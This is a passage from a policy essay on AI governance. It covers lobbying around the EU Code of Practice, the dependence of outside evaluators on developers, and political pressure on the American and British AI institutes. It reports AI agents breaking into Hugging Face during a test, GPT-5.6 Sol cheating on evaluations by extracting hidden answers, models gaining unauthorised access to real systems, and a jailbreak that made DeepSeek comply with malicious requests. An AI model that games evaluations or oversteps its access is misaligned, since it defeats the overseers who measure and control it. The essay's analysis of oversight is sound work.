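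CDT finds gaps in the other laws too. The platform rules require risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for dominant companies don't cover every model developer and contain no duty to assess risks to rights. Data protection law may apply to a model, but regulators decide that case by case.

Another of the drafters' reasons was that they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". In *Civil society’s urgent warning*, campaign groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 objected that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that the frameworks from Meta and Google left out bias.

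If the groups are right about the frameworks, developers could have influenced the Code without lobbying anyone, because a regulator that uses their frameworks as a model will tend to adopt the developers' choice of risks. But the drafters didn't copy the companies completely, since they kept manipulation on the compulsory list even after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.

### Access to the drafters

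Model developers had meetings with the drafters that other participants didn't have. The second draft lists "provider workshops" among the main features of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups that oppose corporate lobbying, reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. They included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

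About 350 other organisations could take part only through the general meetings and written consultations. They submitted meeting questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. During meetings, they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers had promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops but never did.

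Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be fair, since developers were a small minority of the 1,000 participants but had better access than the rest.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Everyone could comment in writing, and the first draft drew 354 responses. But in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission offered model developers dedicated workshops and said only that the drafters planned to invite civil society to additional ones. ARTICLE 19's Dinah van der Geest said that when civil society did get its own workshop, the organisers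 told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

Meeting developers separately made practical sense because they would have to carry out the Code's tests and knew which were feasible. But that is a stronger argument for holding technical workshops than for withholding the minutes from everyone else.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants the Commission hired to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which would have given them some influence over what the drafters read. A professor who studies conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European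 Ombudsman.

The most serious complaint about access came from members of the European Parliament and concerned the last weeks of drafting. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, quotes them as saying that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Commission had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes. They also said these changes weakened public transparency and risk assessment.

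### Did lobbying move discrimination?

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl saw confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional item in the EU's risk list. The investigators conclude that the companies coordinated their positions, though both companies could also have copied the wording from a shared source such as a trade association.

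The third draft contained the change the companies had asked for, but this doesn't prove that the drafters made it because of the request. The papers went to governments, and the investigation doesn't show whether the drafters read them or heard the same argument in a workshop.

The companies named one of the five compulsory risks, discrimination, and the drafters removed it. But the drafters' legal reasoning would have led them to the same choice even if no company had commented, because discrimination is the risk of the five most obviously present in weaker models.

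The companies did have leverage. The Commission would be embarrassed if the largest developers refused to sign the Code, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes. One anonymous civil society representative thought the drafters wanted to give companies enough to get them to sign. The American government also applied pressure. In February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI. The government's letter against the Code became public only in late April, so it is poor evidence of what influenced the draft published on 11 March.

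The drafters didn't give industry everything it wanted. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation, yet CDT credits the third draft with strengthening the requirement for it. An industry association still called the final text too prescriptive.

Google and Microsoft may also have persuaded the drafters with a sound legal argument. In that case, lobbying would have caused the change, but not through pressure. The unequal access would still matter, because campaign groups got their own workshop only after the drafters had moved discrimination. The minutes of the developers' workshops and the drafters' notes on the second draft could show who first proposed the change and whether the drafters had already reached the same view.

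### Signatures and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 companies and organisations had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the Commission's list of signatories.

OpenAI's governance framework covers the four compulsory risks, but readers can't tell from it whether the company considered discrimination and decided that it wasn't a systemic risk, or never examined it closely. The AI Office can more easily find out, because signatories must send it a report on each model and on how they assessed its risks.

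The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and demand information from them, including the list of risks that signatories compiled and their reasons for rejecting any.

The AI Office can also bring neglected risks back into consideration without rewriting the Code, because signatories must take account of relevant information from the Office when they compile their lists. If it sent them the research on dialect prejudice, for example, they would have to consider it and be ready to defend their conclusion. To do this, the Office needs staff who follow the research. In July 2025 the drafters warned that nobody at the Office was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 people.

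## Outside evaluators who depend on developers for access and money

The EU's code usually requires outside evaluators, who need access to a developer's model and often to its confidential records. Only the developer can grant this access, so the developer can influence what an honest evaluator finds and how much of it the public learns.

### From invitation to publication

Outside evaluators usually test a model at the developer's invitation. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, lists 15 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission. A developer that keeps its models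 closed can prevent a harsh evaluator from testing them before release by not inviting it.

The two sides then sign a contract, which normally includes a non-disclosure agreement. This agreement can keep even the existence of an evaluation secret. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer made it, and that they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy protects the developer's plans from rivals, but if the developer cancels an evaluation partway through, the public may never learn that it began.

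The developer also decides which versions of a model the evaluator can use. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This access can affect the result, because a model that refuses to write an attack looks less dangerous than the same model without guardrails, and an evaluator who sees only the answers may not notice that the model cheated to get them.

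Sometimes a developer has a good reason to refuse access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had reasoned and cooperated during the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that they could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it. The investigators had to rely on records of what the model had done.

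OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. At OpenAI's request, one of them was whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. This is a reasonable question, but the answer could shift some blame from OpenAI's models to the test. The agreement excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were effective. The investigators could answer all seven questions correctly and still leave readers unable to judge whether something similar would happen again.

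METR had just published a proposal for investigations that would also trace such behaviour back to training. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI at first offered two days on site. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for every agent that had used a shared message board. The investigators learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. METR significantly revised its report after the extra visits. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra time and data, but even an honest report written after the first two days would have contained mistakes.

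The developer usually reviews a draft before publication. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. An accurate paraphrase can still make an agent's behaviour seem less alarming than the agent's own words would.

OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigators' work. OpenAI could therefore write it knowing what they had found, but METR did not see the report in advance, so the investigators had no chance to correct it.

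### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept the problems secret because a company that had the answers could train a model on them, which would make the model's score meaningless. The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements and were not allowed to discuss them by email.

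Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

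Epoch asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI granted it only shortly before 20 December, when the company announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25%. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that contributors had not been told about the funding. The poster believed that some of the paper's authors hadn't known either, and had heard second-hand that OpenAI had the answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed in a reply that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He called the secrecy a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch had told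 some mathematicians that an AI company was funding the work, but not which one.

The contract only partly explains this silence. Besiroglu said the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. But Epoch later acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Had it told all of them, those who objected to working for any AI company could have withdrawn.

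Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other readers pointed out that a company can benefit from having a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model on the test and developing the ones that do best.

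An invented example shows how this inflates a score. A company has 20 versions of a model, and each can solve 20% of problems of a certain kind. On a test of 300 such problems, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If these variations are independent, the best score will average about 24%. The company can truthfully report that score and say it never trained on the test, but the version it picked is no better than the others.

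A holdout set, made up of problems whose solutions the company has never seen, guards against this. On a new set, the chosen version would score about 20% on average, like the rest. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that Epoch already had such a set, but bruce pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that it did not yet exist. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had said that it was still being developed. The Decoder reported that Glazer believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

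Epoch planned a holdout set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. Fifty problems are enough to expose a model that has memorised answers but too few to detect the four-point gain in the example, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score from 13% to 37% on the set.

Neither the post nor Epoch's replies contain evidence that OpenAI inflated its score. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the problems to guide o3's development, and OpenAI had held them for only a few months. But OpenAI had seen a test that its competitors had not, and people who read the score in December did not know this.

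Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to announce both publicly. It can test any company's models on the OpenAI problems and publish the results, but still needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. Epoch now publishes a list of funders with dates, amounts and purposes, ranging from $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025 to $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, both from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Critics of FrontierMath wanted to know who had funded it and who had seen the answers, and a list of funders would have addressed only the first concern.

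### METR's terms

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies. It relies on donations and does not accept them from employees of the leading developers. In August 2026 it announced raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it does accept "significant free tokens", which let it use the companies' models for free.

METR depends on developers much more for access than for money. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used, in six days, about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI gave it. That is less than 1% of what METR had recently raised, so it could probably have paid for the computing itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts or the right to enter OpenAI's offices.

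The table compares the terms of three pieces of METR's work on OpenAI.

| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Hugging Face, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | None | None |
| Computing | Free tokens, under METR's general terms | Free tokens, under METR's general terms | About $400,000 in free credits |
| Confidentiality | METR removed some details | Non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except the broad scope and terms |
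| Company approval | OpenAI reviewed the report | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | OpenAI decided on redactions and gave other comments |
| Effect, according to METR | None on conclusions or tone | None on conclusions, takeaways or tone | Edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR more access than usual. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said this helped it carry out a more meaningful evaluation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Lucas Sato, a member of METR's staff, later listed what METR had removed from the public report: details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about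 an interim report. The public therefore could not see everything in the answers that had reassured METR.

METR was more explicit about OpenAI's power in its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, warning readers that OpenAI "would have had the legal right to block" conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential information, and it considered such a check reasonable. But it advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had opened its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the same note about the requirement for approval.

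The Hugging Face report is the only one of the three in which METR describes changing its tone after comments from OpenAI. Some of those edits may simply have made the report fairer or clearer. But METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive claims.

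This is unusually direct evidence of how dependence affects an evaluator, because it comes from the evaluator itself. OpenAI did not need to make a threat to have this effect. METR was also partly concerned that the public would learn less about future incidents if companies stopped inviting investigators. But if every evaluator reasons this way, developers will get gentler treatment for agreeing to investigations that nobody can force them to accept.

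METR still publishes serious criticism. It reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. These examples show that METR does not simply approve whatever its partners want, but they cannot show how often it has softened a criticism.

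### Three scores for one model

An evaluator's choices can affect a result as much as the conditions the developer sets. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure even within those settings.

METR measures a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks that take skilled people from a few minutes to a day, then estimating the length of task the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer, so METR had to decide how to score those attempts.

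Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate is 40%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. If the evaluator discards the attempts in which the model cheated, the rate is 67% (four out of six). The model's time horizon is therefore probably shorter than 16 hours under the first rule and longer under the other two.

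METR published the result of all three rules for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given, and far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three estimates come from the same runs of the same model, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

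Each rule has reasonable arguments for it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do a job as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success probably overstates that ability, since copying an answer can be much easier than working it out. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing whether the model could have solved the task honestly, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

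A developer could have reasons to prefer either extreme. A figure of 270 hours would impress customers and investors, while 11.3 hours would make it easier to argue that the model does not need stricter safeguards. A standard rule stops an evaluator from choosing the result it likes best. But if METR had published only the figure its standard rule produced, readers would not have known how much that figure depended on the rule.

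METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR based this conclusion, its most important one about safety, on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Publication rights and funding

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that outside evaluators should have expertise, economic and operational independence from the developer, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Not all of Anthropic's own evaluators meet these four conditions.

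Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which also provides access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require it to remove information in certain categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the categories as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms are much stronger than those METR had with OpenAI in June.

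OpenAI's agreement with Apollo protects unfavourable findings, but thezvi quotes a rule in it that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from false rumours. It also lets the company block publication of a true account that only one employee can give, although Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

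Economic independence is harder to achieve. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that any evaluator working inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Accenture would probably fail that test, and it could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic.

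One proposed solution is pooled funding. Several developers or donors pay into a fund and someone else chooses the evaluators, so no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing for payment. METR already receives money from philanthropic pools, including one run by Longview Philanthropy. A pool financed by developers could support smaller evaluators that cannot raise enough from donors, but developers would need to stay out of its decisions, because they all benefit from lenient evaluators. The industry has not agreed on such a system. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the question of how to fund evaluators was still unanswered.

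With FrontierMath, the developer could see the test, and money would not solve that problem. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot that addresses it technically. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the company's staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An evaluator can use such a system to test an unreleased model without giving the developer a chance to prepare for the prompts.

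### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, six METR researchers had Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

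OpenAI's agreements with its four evaluators, signed on 16 November, are narrower. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, although it had proposed a much broader survey. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and plans a longer second assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

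Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to inform OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible acquisition target is an awkward choice of independent assessor.

Deeper access can uncover problems that a developer has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, and found three. SecurityWeek reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, the company came across a batch of transcripts that the search had left out. The batch contained a fourth case, which Anthropic found only because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider.

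But embedded evaluators also have more to lose. METR's concern about its relationships with companies affected its judgement calls after only six days at OpenAI. A team that spends months in a developer's offices gets to know the people it is assessing, and a falling-out could end its current work and its access to future models.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government agency, and the bank cannot dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell adds that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff. He argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

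Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. Balesni and Korbak, two of the researchers OpenAI fired, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying his former colleagues are "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who believe Balesni are likely to tell evaluators less.

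Whether closer access justifies an evaluator's greater reliance on the developer depends mostly on the right to publish. An embedded evaluator that needs permission to publish may discover a serious danger and be unable to warn anyone, while the developer can still advertise the evaluator's presence. METR's terms at Anthropic largely avoid this problem, because METR takes no payment and can publish criticism over the company's objections. But the arrangement is voluntary, so METR has no legal right to stay if Anthropic decides to end it.

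## Political pressure on government AI testers

Government institutes rely on politicians rather than developers for their funding, and politicians also appoint their directors and can change what they study. The United States and Britain both founded AI safety institutes in November 2023 and removed "Safety" from their names in 2025. The American government also told its standards agency to delete references to several harms.

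### What the American institute was for

President Joe Biden's administration placed the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets measurement standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the institute would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them, and study "emerging AI risks" and "known impacts". A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the institute's tasks.

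The institute could not compel companies to cooperate, so it relied on voluntary agreements, including those it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies pressed Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. A testing body that could not block releases probably suited them. Politicians close to Trump were less supportive. Senator Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the committee that oversees AI policy, was a vocal critic of Biden's executive order on AI, which the institute was helping to carry out.

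The new administration seems to have settled late on a new name for the AI Safety Institute. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported a planned name that still contained "Safety" and a draft press release that left the institute's duties largely unchanged. Within days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares the tasks in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* with the institute's tasks in 2023.

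| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The most advanced models | Capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Risks named | Emerging risks and known impacts, including discrimination | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
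| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Their capabilities, security flaws and use for foreign influence |
| Other countries | Joint work with allied institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Outside partners | Universities, industry, government and civil society | Industry, as its main contact in government |

FedScoop, which covers government technology, thought CAISI's main role looked "more or less the same". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Each is partly right, because CAISI still tested models for the dangers that developers' safety frameworks emphasise, but its agenda no longer included discrimination or the authentication of AI-generated content.

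Discrimination dropped out because CAISI's mandate was now about national security. The word "demonstrable" doesn't explain the change, since a researcher can demonstrate discrimination in an afternoon by giving a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, while nobody can safely demonstrate a biological attack planned with a chatbot.

CAISI's duty to oppose foreign regulation also gives it a conflict of interest when it tests American models. If it reported that an American model was dangerous, a European regulator could cite the report to justify the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to resist.

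### Instructions about words

The government had already changed the terms for outside researchers. In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised cooperation agreement to its consortium of more than 280 organisations that helped the institute develop guidelines. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that NIST told these partners to remove "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had strongly encouraged them to find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or economic status. This account of the agreement is second-hand, but it fits the executive order against "ideological bias" in AI that Trump had signed in January.

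The agreement covered only joint work with NIST, so a university could still study discrimination with other funding. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that the order had begun to reach government scientists too, though she added that NIST had dealt with tensions between science and politics before.

Pressure also came from outside government. On 7 March the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) filed a public-records request for the institute's documents from the Biden years containing terms such as "misinformation", "disinformation" and "harmful bias". Officials who know their opponents are searching for a word may stop writing it down, and perhaps stop working on the subject. Such requests are still a legitimate way to hold an agency to account, and journalists could use them to trace industry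 lobbying.

In July 2025 a White House plan directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The revision was to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to the text of the plan in Emerging Technology Observatory's *2025 AI Action Plan*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. NIST's 2024 companion guide to generative AI does discuss it, so the White House may have had that document in mind.

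NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. Its *Super intelligence* web page, updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework among the agency's AI work. Companies can keep using the original, including its advice on managing harmful bias, until a new edition replaces it.

### Britain's narrower change

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after US Vice-President JD Vance had called for less regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Fortune (2025) reported that the British government said the institute would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-fuelled disinformation. The timing is consistent with a wish to please Washington but doesn't prove that this was the motive. Britain had also declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI, so ministers may already have been moving in the same direction as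 Washington.

The institute didn't give up social questions altogether, since its research programme still includes AI's effects on individuals and society.

### What the institutes tested

Under the Action Plan, CAISI also had to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models two months later. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

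That last result measures misinformation, even though CAISI's parent agency had orders to delete the word from its guidance. CAISI evidently had the methods to study political falsehoods in AI, and the government wanted it to use them on Chinese models.

CAISI later assessed two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the agency has revealed little about how it evaluates models, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

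CAISI has a practical reason to publish more about Chinese models than American ones. Anyone can download the Chinese models, so CAISI, like METR, needs no permission to test them or report what it finds. It gets access to unreleased American models only under voluntary agreements, which a developer could end if it disliked the published results. But voluntary access doesn't rule out public reports, since the American and British institutes published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024.

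Much of CAISI's and NIST's other work was about methods and would be useful under any government. NIST lists publications on monitoring AI systems after release and on the statistics of model evaluations, and CAISI's research blog covers how AI agents cheat on tests.

In May 2026 NIST reorganised the consortium around measurement, innovation and adoption, and dropped "Safety" from its name. One of its six new task groups still covers misinformation, along with leaks of sensitive data and faulty reasoning. The group works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. It therefore focuses on false statements that might mislead an analyst, which leaves out most of the harm that propaganda could do to voters. Another group restarted the consortium's earlier work on chemical and biological security.

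NIST also addressed a risk that Lutnick's statement had not named. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans, published in autumn 2026, for guidance on incidents in which capable agents go beyond their assigned task during training or testing. NIST also plans a consortium task group on monitoring and containing agents. The work came from a workshop that the administration's own Action Plan had called for, so the plan allowed work on at least one risk outside the list of weapons and cyberattacks.

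The British institute's work on cyberattacks fits its new name well, but its work on persuasion fits less well. In December 2025 it reported that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth two years earlier. In a study published in *Science* the same month, the institute and its academic partners had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with AI models. The techniques that made the models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute followed this study in June 2026 with the comparison of AI systems and expert human persuaders.

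British researchers kept studying how AI could spread false political claims after ministers said disinformation was no longer a focus. They could reasonably call this security research, because a hostile government might use AI this way during an election. Discrimination is harder to present as a security problem, and neither the cyber nor the persuasion research measures it.

The testers' publications followed the change in mandate fairly closely in the United States and less closely in Britain. The American record is hard to interpret, however, because CAISI may have tested American models thoroughly and reported the results only to their developers or to other agencies.

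### Should elected governments choose the risks?

The American government's strongest defence is that it had told voters what it would do. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted by The National (2026), promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which it said "imposes radical left-wing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Biden's officials had also chosen the institute's first tasks for political reasons, so those tasks were not a neutral starting point.

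The administration also had a principled objection to official work on misinformation. A government body that measures misinformation has to decide which claims are false, and people who trust one government to decide this may not trust the next. The same objection applies to CAISI's test of Chinese narratives, though the administration raised it only about domestic claims.

CAISI also has to specialise because it is small, with a budget of $10 million a year. Universities can test a public model for bias without government help, but few can combine biological or cyber testing with intelligence about real attackers. It makes sense for CAISI to spend its money on tests that others can't run.

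Specialisation can't justify deleting references to discrimination from the framework, however, because keeping them takes no staff away from biosecurity. Once they are gone, a company can follow the official guide and still overlook discrimination.

The argument that outsiders can do the government's work is weakest for climate change, because only the developers know how much electricity they use for training. If the government stops asking them, the climate harm from training may go unmeasured.

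Commercial influence is harder to find here than in the European Code. Google and Microsoft asked EU governments to make assessing discrimination risks optional, but no similar request to the American government seems to have come to light. The companies' known lobbying supported the institute. They may still benefit from the change, since a government that doesn't measure discrimination is less likely to regulate it, but that benefit is poor evidence that they caused the change.

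### The International AI Safety Report

An international scientific report is harder for one government to redirect, but a government can decline to endorse it. The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, told TIME that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not answer TIME's questions, so it is unclear whether officials objected to the contents or wanted less to do with international bodies. The United States had left the World Health Organization a few weeks earlier.

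More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, as do companies and civil society groups. The writers, led by Bengio, decide what to change, so neither a government nor a developer can veto a finding. The American refusal somewhat reduced the report's political weight but gave officials no power over the text.

Reviewers can influence a document they can't veto, especially if the writers hope for their support. The UN's climate panel deals with this by publishing reviewers' comments alongside the authors' replies. Doing the same here would let readers see what changes the American officials and the AI companies had asked for.

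### A centre without a director

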